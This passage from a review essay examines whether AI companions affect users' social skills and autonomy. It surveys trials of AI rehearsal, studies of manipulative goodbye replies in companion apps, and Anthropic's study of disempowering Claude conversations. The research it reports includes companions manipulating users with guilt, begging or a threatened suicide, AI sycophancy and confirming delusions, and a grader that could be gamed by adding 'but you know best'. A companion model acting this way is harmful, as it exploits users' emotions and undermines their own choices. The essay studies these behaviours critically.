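Replacing an AI companion with something else may help more than just trying to cut down or stop. Shen and colleagues found that people described cutting down or stopping as helpful in 13 of 28 Reddit entries and unhelpful in the other 15. People described replacing the chatbot with other activities or with real people as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. The numbers are tiny, and people who already had someone to turn to probably found quitting easier.

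The companion can also make leaving harder. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults with AI partners, describes companions that begged for love or claimed to need care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A user who stays after that may do so out of guilt rather than craving. Researchers who count failed attempts to quit should ask what the app did when the user tried.

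### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet combined the strengths of these two kinds of evidence by running a deactivation experiment among committed companion users. Such an experiment would recruit people who had talked to the same companion most days for at least six months, then randomly assign them to go without it for a month or for a day. The researchers would block only the companion, leave participants an ordinary assistant for practical tasks, and check that they weren't using the assistant as a substitute.

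Researchers would ask participants how well their relationships with people met their needs, separately from how they felt about the AI. They would also record how often participants saw others and give them a task to do without AI help. Surveys would have to continue for several months after the companion came back, because the effects on competence and autonomy in the ChatGPT experiment appeared late. The company would also have to preserve the companion's memories and underlying model, or participants might find it unfamiliar when they returned.

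A separation experiment could do the most harm to the people researchers could learn the most from. Do and colleagues found an increase in suicidal expression, so no ethics committee should treat a month's separation as a minor inconvenience. Researchers could exclude anyone at high risk, warn participants well in advance, check on them daily and restore the companion on request. But each exclusion would make the sample less like the users people worry about, and those who found the separation hardest would be the first to ask for their companion back. A large payment could also push someone short of money into a separation they would otherwise refuse.

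A gentler design would recruit only people who already wanted a break and randomise whether they started now or in two months. Everyone would get help with something they had chosen, and those still waiting would be the comparison group. The results might not apply to contented users, but they would be useful to people deciding whether to stop.

That design would still leave out someone like Irene, who is housebound, talks to an AI for most of the day and doesn't want to give it up. Taking it away to see whether she became lonelier would be cruel, and probably pointless if she had nobody else to turn to. Researchers could send her regular visitors at the same time, but then they wouldn't know whether any improvement came from losing the AI or from having company.

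## Do companions make people better at dealing with others?

ChatGPT users who took a two-week break from AI later felt more competent, but nobody tested whether they had become more capable. Research on companions also often measures how competent people feel without testing their ability. A companion might make a user better at comforting a sister or settling an argument at work, or it might only make them think they are better. Competence in SDT means being effective as well as feeling effective, so researchers need to measure both.

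People are poor judges of their own social skill. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job or a parent. Afterwards, 87% said they had largely shown that they understood their partner's pain, while an AI judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The judge may have been strict, but people's ratings of themselves also had almost no relationship with its scores, so those who thought they had done well scored about the same as those who had doubts.

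People's confidence can even fall as their skills improve. People who practised arguments with a system called *Rehearsal* (2023) handled a live conflict better than people who had only watched a training video and read notes, yet they rated themselves as more inclined to force their own way. The researchers suspect that practice taught them to recognise their bad habits. A study that measured only how competent people felt could therefore report a loss in people who had improved.

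### A test without the AI

To find out whether a companion had improved Dan's social ability, researchers would need to watch him deal with a real person. With his phone switched off, Dan could try to put things right with an actor playing a friend he has let down. He would do this before he got the companion and again several months later. Raters would then score the recordings without knowing whether he had used a companion or which recording came first. A third test some weeks later would show whether any improvement had lasted. A randomly assigned comparison group would take the same tests, because people often do better the second time even without a companion.

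Skills need to be measured with the AI switched off, because help can improve performance without teaching anything. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to AI while they practised mathematics. During practice, students with a ChatGPT-style assistant got grades 48% higher than those of students without AI, but their grades were 17% lower once the assistant was removed. A version with prompts designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and prevented most of the later harm, but the gain disappeared without the assistant. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

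The same thing could happen with social problems. P5, a companion user Eom and Renner interviewed, told his AI about a misunderstanding with his wife, and it helped him see what was going on. That may have been good for the marriage, but it doesn't show that P5 now understands his wife better without help. Algahtani (2026), in *Using natural language processing to support digital communication*, gave 16 autistic people a tool that interpreted online conversations in real time. Their communication became clearer over eight weeks of using it. That may be all they need if they can always have the tool to hand, but it isn't evidence that their own skills improved.

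### How practice could build skill, and how easy company could weaken it

Suppose Dan wants to tell his boss that he can't keep working so many late shifts. An AI could help him prepare in four steps:

1. He tries out an opening that he would be too nervous to try on his boss. If it goes badly, nothing happens.
2. The AI points out that he apologised four times and never actually asked for fewer shifts.
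3. He tries again, and the AI plays a less patient boss.
4. He talks to his real boss and finds that he can cope, which makes the next difficult conversation less frightening.

The last two steps resemble exposure therapy, in which people face gradually harder versions of what they fear. If Dan stops after the third step, he may get very good at talking to an AI about his shifts without reducing the number he works.

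A companion could also weaken Dan's social skills by being too easy to get on with. When a friend misreads one of his messages and takes offence, he has to notice, explain himself and perhaps apologise. When she wants to see a different film, they have to compromise. When she's too tired to talk, he has to accept it without deciding that she has gone off him. An app that rarely acts offended, goes along with whatever he wants and is always available gives him little practice at this. If he spends more evenings with it and fewer with her, he may handle the next quarrel worse, which would give him another reason to prefer the app.

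*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a version of this argument, while accepting that AI can also help people fill gaps in their social skills. The argument assumes that the companion replaces time spent with other people. Maya talks to hers for three hours a day, but she still gets plenty of practice at compromise with her partner, band and friends. The argument also assumes that social skills fade without use. That seems plausible for someone who barely speaks to anyone for years, but a man who has been making up with his sister after arguments since childhood probably won't forget how in six months.

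### Trials of AI rehearsal

Researchers have tested the benefits of practice much more thoroughly than the harms of undemanding company. Besides *Rehearsal* and the comforting exercise, three trials tested practice with AI. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had novice counsellors practise on AI patients. In *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained health students and professionals to talk to a patient who doesn't yet know that her cancer is incurable. *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial of Noora, a chatbot that teaches autistic people to respond supportively when someone mentions their feelings.

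| Skill | People | Comparison group | Partner in the test | Main result for AI practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving a conflict | 40 | Training video and notes only | A person, by text | About twice as many appeals to shared interests, and a third as many threats and other power moves |
| Comforting someone | 968 | AI practice without feedback | An AI | 0.98 SD more improvement |
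| Counselling | 94 | AI practice without feedback | An AI | 0.72 SD more improvement in empathy |
| Discussing incurable cancer | 51 | Reading | An actor | 0.92 SD more improvement |
| Responding to feelings (autistic participants) | 30 | Waiting list | A person, by video | Supportive responses rose from 17% to 51%, with almost no change on the waiting list |

These effects are large for such short training. Four of the five programmes took well under two hours, and Noora users did ten brief exercises a day, five days a week, for about four weeks. But people usually improve most on the exact skill they have just practised, and each trial tested something very close to what it taught.

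### Practice without feedback

Feedback seems to matter more than practice. In the comforting trial, everyone had three conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble. Only 3% of those who got no feedback improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 22% of those who got advice from an AI coach between conversations. Two videos of a human coach, about a minute and a half long in total, produced more than half as much average improvement as the AI coach (0.55 SD). Much of what people needed was therefore probably simple advice, such as to ask questions and not rush to offer solutions.

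The coach and the judge both ran on GPT-4o, so participants might have learned to please GPT-4o rather than to comfort people. Kumar and colleagues checked this by showing pairs of conversations to 150 people, who mostly preferred the ones with higher scores. The coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. The curve the researchers fitted to these choices implies that people would prefer a conversation scoring 2.9 points higher about 58% of the time, though the paper reports roughly two-thirds. Either way, most people would notice the improvement less than the effect size of 0.98 SD suggests.

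In the counselling trial, more worryingly, novices who practised for 20 minutes without feedback showed strong empathy in a smaller share of their replies, a drop of about 10 percentage points. Yet their confidence in skills such as listening and asking open questions rose by 0.44 SD. With feedback, empathy did not fall, and novices became better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said.

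Louie and colleagues suggest that the novices learned from how the AI patients reacted. The patients were sceptical of advice, so novices in both groups gave inappropriate advice less often. But the patients responded similarly to caring and uncaring remarks, and novices without a coach to correct them gradually stopped making caring remarks. If that explanation is right, it could apply to companions too. Someone whose companion replies just as warmly whether or not they ask how it is doing may stop asking.

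The fall in empathy is less certain than the benefit of feedback. Participants met a different AI patient in the final conversation, and that patient may have drawn less empathy from everyone. This can't explain the gap between the two groups, because both met the same patients. The trial also had no group without AI, and automated classifiers with moderate accuracy scored the replies.

### Do the gains reach real people?

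The cancer trial comes closest to the ideal test. Participants talked to a human actor before and after training, without AI help. The actor rated each conversation, and so did four other people who didn't know the participant's group or whether the conversation took place before or after training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI group improved from 0.52 to 0.67 and the reading group from 0.59 to 0.65.

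The two groups therefore finished almost level. People with low starting scores tend to catch up anyway, which may explain some of the AI group's larger gain. For one of the three skills, Haut and colleagues compared participants who had started at similar levels. The AI group still improved more, but its advantage shrank from 0.85 to 0.65 SD. The AI training also combined practice with feedback, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

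The conflict trial also used a human partner, a researcher who didn't know which training each participant had received. People who practised with the AI and people who only watched the video and read the notes did about equally well on a quiz about conflict strategies, so practice seems to have helped people apply the strategies rather than learn more about them. One participant who hadn't practised said the strategies were "a lot harder to implement and stick to" than to read about. People can also have the skill and not want to use it. Two people who had practised with the AI did well on the quiz but then hardly tried to cooperate, and one explained that the other person had been rude and didn't deserve to win.

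Noora's results are encouraging because they carried over from an app to conversations with people. But Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) says the conversation partner was a member of the research team who made remarks designed to invite empathy. Friends don't usually give such clear openings. The waiting-list group got no attention or alternative training, so the trial can't show that the AI did better than, say, a worksheet. A smaller study followed three autistic interns at a hospital, whose job coaches slipped emotional remarks into ordinary conversation. All three responded more supportively after they started using Noora. Three people are too few to generalise from, but this study came closer to everyday life than any of the others.

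All of these tests took place during training or soon after it. Nobody has shown that people are still better at arguing or comforting others six months later, or that their friends and partners notice a difference. Longer trials in ordinary settings are rare. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed 25 students for five weeks of a psychotherapy course, but it compared ways of reviewing a practice session rather than testing practice against no practice.

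Evidence on social anxiety is weaker still. *VChatter* (2025) describes a system in which one AI acts as a therapist and plans the exercises, while others play characters in increasingly difficult situations. Ten people used it for six days, and their accounts suggested less anxiety and less avoidance of other people. Wang and Hong (2026), in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, had an AI write vivid scenes of feared situations for people to imagine facing. The 19 participants' experiences suggest this can help with preparation. Both studies show that the idea is workable, but neither can show that anxious people would cope better in real social situations. Feeling less anxious wouldn't prove greater skill either, though it might lead people to socialize more and learn from doing so.

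### A companion is not a trainer

None of the trials in the table tested an AI companion. The trainers gave people a specific task and told them what they were doing wrong. Noora uses prewritten prompts and doesn't hold open-ended conversations. One of its developers, Lynn Kern Koegel, says it "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement".

Another difference is that people in the comforting trial comforted the AI, whereas companions usually comfort their users, as Dan's does. Students who texted the supportive chatbot Sam showed it far less empathy than other students showed each other, so an ordinary companion may give its user little practice in caring for someone.

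Companions may also be poor partners for practising conflict. *Rehearsal* found that GPT-4, when simply asked to act out a conflict, gave in too quickly and sometimes offered solutions before the user had made any effort. To fix this, *Rehearsal* added a system that tracked how well the user was handling the argument and made the AI yield only when the user had handled it well enough. Newer models may be better at staying in role, but a company has little reason to make a companion hard to get along with unless users ask for that.

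Open-ended chatbots could still help some people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, but did not run a randomised trial. They also looked at how lonely and anxious people felt rather than how they treated others.

Some users deliberately use companions for training. P8 in Eom and Renner's study built a "social relationship simulator" with characters based on different attachment styles, and used it to practise social situations. A character made for practical help can also become a companion. P3 created one to help with a new job in healthcare, began chatting to her about other things and eventually called her a friend.

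P8's simulator suggests that rehearsal helps. P7 used a therapeutic chat for six months to analyse social interactions and then felt able to manage alone, which suggests that feedback helps. P14 became more confident and keener for company, which suggests that a companion makes people more willing to approach others. These explanations lead to different predictions. If they are right, P7 should now be better at telling what a stranger is feeling, while P14 should start more conversations but won't necessarily handle them any better.

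These accounts are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't show that anyone's skills improved. They rely on people's judgements of their own ability, and in the comforting trial such judgements barely matched performance. Eom and Renner also recruited all 20 participants from Reddit forums about AI companions and chatbots, which people who tried a companion and got nothing from it are unlikely to visit. P7 had used the chat for six months and might have improved over that time without it.

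### Has anyone measured a loss of social skill?

No published study appears to have tested companion users' social skills and found a decline. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* refers to "mounting evidence" that sustained use can degrade social skills and networks, but the evidence is much stronger for changes in how people spend their time and what they expect of others. *Living with AI Companions* found that heavier users spent somewhat less time with people in person, which would give them fewer chances to practise. After talking to a sycophantic AI, people also expected that making themselves understood by those close to them would take more effort. Neither finding shows that people became worse at dealing with others.

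De Freitas considers a four-week trial and a year-long panel study the strongest evidence for concern about social skills and lost human contact, but notes that neither had a control group without AI. Nobody has run the kind of test that would show whether companions harm social skills, so the question remains open.

The mathematics trial suggests looking at teenagers first. Its students did worse than classmates who had never had AI, which means they had missed some learning, not forgotten what they knew. A 13-year-old who confides in a companion may likewise never acquire some social skills, whereas an adult would have to lose skills built up over decades to become worse at dealing with others. A before-and-after comparison could miss the harm to the teenager, who might handle quarrels better at 15 than at 13, as most people do, and still have fallen behind friends who spent those two years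 falling out and making up.

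## Do users still direct their own choices?

Someone who handles quarrels badly can still run their own life, and someone with excellent social skills may find that an app runs part of it. Researchers can test companion users' autonomy, in SDT's sense, with three questions:

- Does the person endorse their use on reflection, considering what it costs them as well as how it feels?
- Can they stop when they decide to?
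- Do their decisions still answer to their own reasons, so that they would turn down advice that clashed with what they know or care about?

Users can direct some of their choices but not others. Dan might be glad he has his app and find it easy to put down, yet have left a girlfriend because it told him to. Another user might make every decision for herself except when to go to sleep.

### Does endorsement count if the companion encouraged it?

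Suppose that in January, Dan thinks an hour a night with the app is plenty. The app tells him it missed him, suggests one more story when he mentions going to bed, and says his friends never listen to him like this. By September, he spends three hours a night on it. When a researcher asks him to think it over, he says this is how he wants to spend his evenings.

There is a good case for believing a user who says his choices are his own, even if a companion has influenced them. Other people shape everyone's tastes. A man who loves football because his father took him to matches still chooses for himself when he spends his Saturdays watching it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) accepts that people form their desires through relationships. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing recommender systems from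 changing what users want, because users often consent to the change. For example, someone might put on a jazz playlist in order to learn to like jazz.

The argument against this is that the app helped to shape the judgment now used to defend it, which is the concern behind socioaffective alignment. His father influenced him too, but didn't earn money from each extra match. *The Intercepted Self* also suggests that companions might enable desires people would not otherwise have developed. The trials of warmth and sycophancy provide some evidence for these concerns. A month with a warm AI made people more inclined to seek AI company in future, and just over half of another group chose a sycophantic AI over two alternatives.

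*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes in preference from manipulation. It emphasises meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one wants, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. For Dan, the question becomes how he came to want three hours and whether he would have agreed to that process. In January he might have welcomed an app that helped him open up, but not one that disparaged his friends. His January view shouldn't settle the matter either, because he hadn't yet tried the app and people often change their minds for good reasons.

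It seems best to treat Dan's endorsement as evidence and test it. Researchers could ask him at the start which changes he would welcome, later show him how often the app had urged him to stay, and ask again after two weeks without the app. His answer might change, since ChatGPT users who took a two-week break felt more autonomous two weeks after getting AI back. Researchers could also randomly assign new users to versions that do or don't urge them to stay, and see whether the users who were urged came to endorse longer use. But if Dan knows how the app influenced him and still wants his three hours after the break, the choice seems to be his.

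### What apps do when someone says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to end a conversation. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now".

On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the companion would suffer.

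Some of these replies are milder than "manipulative" suggests, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a possessive reply may have come from a character written to be possessive. Many users also close an app without saying goodbye. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye. If 37% of those goodbyes got a manipulative reply, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would be affected. The share would be higher among the most engaged users, who said goodbye in more than half of their longest conversations.

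De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
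|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 Americans, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment unchanged, so expected enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. Anger also helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, though not why they stayed longer. Others were being polite, like the person who told a pleading Jessie, "You have been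 more than enough."

The paper's headline figure is that manipulative replies increased engagement up to 14-fold, but the comparison group sent almost no messages. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the chat. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and the count of extra messages includes those refusals. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so the replies weren't overriding anyone's own decision to leave. The experiments show that an app can prolong a chat without making it more enjoyable, but not that it can stop someone who is determined to leave.

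More worryingly, the reply that kept people chatting longest put them off no more than a neutral goodbye did, so a company that watches for complaints would have little reason to remove it. People did rate it as more manipulative, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), Harvard VPAL's later summary of the research, adds that curiosity did less to keep people chatting if they perceived a manipulative intent. Telling users about the tactic might therefore help them resist it.

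Guilt explained none of the extra chatting, which isn't surprising after 15 minutes with a stranger, but it may matter much more after a year. Chen and Hiniker classify companions' claims to need care as "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

### Following advice from an AI

Users may also let an AI influence what they do after they log off. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The figure was slightly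 higher when the AI had personal information about them (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). It was still over 60% for the highest-stakes advice.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more willing to change something in the first place. Everyone talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether the advice was better than none.

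Among people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group's rate makes the 75.6% less remarkable, since GPT-4o makes suggestions whatever the subject, and trying a recommended board game would count as following advice. Discussing a personal problem added 16 percentage points, though both figures rely on self-reports.

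A user can follow advice and still act autonomously. If the app suggests that Dan swap late shifts with a colleague, and he thinks it over, sees that it would work and does it, he is acting on his own reasons, even though the app helped him find them. He would be less autonomous if he swapped because he no longer trusted himself to decide, or because he didn't want to disappoint the app. In the trial, he would give the same answer in all three cases.

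Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. That would be alarming if much of the advice had been bad, but participants received little that they should have refused. The researchers' software screened every reply and replaced those it flagged as harmful, and a later check found that only 0.09% of the AI's messages were potentially harmful in the first place.

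A better test of autonomy would vary the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied the justifications for moral advice, and people seldom adopted advice that was badly justified. This suggests that people weigh what an AI tells them, at least when they have no history with it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with people who have confided in the same companion for a year, and include some advice that conflicts with values they stated beforehand. If these users followed good and bad advice equally often, that would be evidence that they no longer based their decisions on their own reasons.

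### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, led the study. The researchers used Claude models to check the conversations for "disempowerment potential", so that nobody had to read them. A conversation had this potential if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values.

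| Category | What happens | Severe example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI may distort what the user believes | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

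Anthropic reports that mild cases were far more common than severe ones, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each category. Personal subjects carried the most risk, with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users showed a strong attachment to Claude. Rates for companion apps could be quite different.

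Sharma and colleagues do not count all reliance as disempowerment. Children defer to parents, and a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but not control of the voyage. Their framework is also broader than autonomy in SDT. They note that someone can act wholeheartedly on a false belief. The most common severe category, which involves false beliefs, therefore provides the least evidence about whether users' choices are their own.

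Users mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answer. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own. Users who acted on false beliefs, however, still gave high ratings, so ratings don't reveal that problem even after the user has acted. In about 50 cases, users sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude had written or coached, and many later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

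### What a transcript can't show

Two women might each ask an AI to write a message ending a relationship, reply "perfect" and send it. One has wanted to leave for a year and couldn't find the words. The other had an argument an hour ago and will regret the message by morning. Only the second woman has acted against her values, but their transcripts could be identical.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measure the potential for harm. Their count of confirmed cases is probably too low, because a user who regrets a message is counted only if they return to the same conversation and say so. Their rates of potential harm probably overstate actual harm, because they include people who would stand by what they delegated. These rates are also per conversation, so they don't show whether many people occasionally hand over a decision or a few people do it every day.

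The classifier's ratings are also uncertain. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could call a mild case moderate and still count as agreeing. It also flagged some conversations in which users had Claude call them "Master", rather than the reverse. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of conversation people rated had changed.

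Interviews could partly settle whether users still direct their own choices. Researchers could ask consenting users a month later which decisions they had discussed with an AI, why they decided as they did, and whether they would do the same again.

### How a companion could make someone freer

An AI can also help people work out what they want. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* found that people used chatbots to think through ethical dilemmas, personal beliefs and questions of meaning, often at times of uncertainty. The paper counts this as support for autonomy but adds that the system limits the conditions under which people reflect. It didn't test whether they became clearer about their values or acted on them more.

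Wanting self-understanding doesn't protect a user from harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 12 people's AI companion conversations that showed signs of relational harm, and found that users in this group were also trying to understand themselves and grow. Researchers therefore can't distinguish healthy from unhealthy use by asking people why they started.

There is better evidence that people speak freely to AI. Some of the most vulnerable users in the Claude study disclosed abuse or suicidal thoughts, including people who couldn't tell professionals how bad things were. *The Intercepted Self* notes that users value a companion's constant availability and lack of judgment. If someone's family has always told him what to believe, the first conversation in which he can say what he thinks may do more for his autonomy than sensible advice. He could discover a desire there that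 he would never have developed at home, and it could be more his own for that reason.

Companions might also help people leave bad situations, but there is very little evidence on this. Sharma and colleagues describe users who ended relationships after Claude called their partner abusive or manipulative. Claude may have helped someone recognize abuse and leave, or, if the partner was merely inconsiderate, it may have ended a relationship the user valued after hearing only one side. A study would need to follow people for months after they left and ask whether they still thought leaving was right. Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis. This seems right, since a long discussion of the user's values would be a poor response to a threat of violence.

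### Designs that leave the choice with the user

A companion can support or undermine Dan's autonomy in quite ordinary moments.

| Moment | Supports autonomy | Undermines autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Dan says goodnight | It says goodnight | It has a secret to tell him first |
| He asks whether to leave his job | It explains the options and asks what matters most to him | It tells him to resign and writes the letter |
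| He complains about his sister | It points out that it has heard only his side | It calls her toxic |
| He wants to cut down | It helps him keep to a limit he sets | It says it will be lonely |
| He wants to change apps | He can take his companion's memories with him | He loses them if he stops paying |

Companions can respect a goodbye, as Flourish did in all 200 tests. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends letting users control what a companion remembers, move their data elsewhere and get technical and emotional support when they leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) advises against displays of fear or suffering that make users protective, unless these serve a clear and beneficial purpose, and recommends that companions welcome news of users' other relationships.

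Few of these designs have been through a trial. The closest evidence is *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a Behavioural Insights Team trial that randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to get no AI help, advice on request, advice by default, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI reduced some common errors of judgment, such as sticking with a plan because of what one has already spent on it, but its effect depended on how the AI offered advice and on the type of error. But the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which makes correcting these errors easier than helping someone decide what they value.

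An AI can irritate users by trying too hard to respect their autonomy. If a user has thought about his job for months and asks for a resignation letter, an AI that keeps asking what matters to him is getting in the way of his decision. Explaining options helps people who are still deciding, but when someone has already decided, the AI should write the letter they asked for.

Developers also can't rely on ordinary training to produce these designs. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which AI developers use during training to predict which replies people will favour. On 360 artificial prompts, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies. The study's own grader sometimes rated identical advice better just because the reply added a phrase like "but you know best", so an AI trained specifically to avoid disempowering replies could learn to attach those words to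 every instruction it gives.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also suggests giving relationships a natural end, as with some Tamagotchi virtual pets, which found a mate and left once their owner had raised them successfully. This would prevent a companion from keeping someone in a relationship for years, but it would also stop users from deciding for themselves when to part. A companion could instead ask users at the start how long they want the relationship to last, remind them when the date comes, and let them change their minds.
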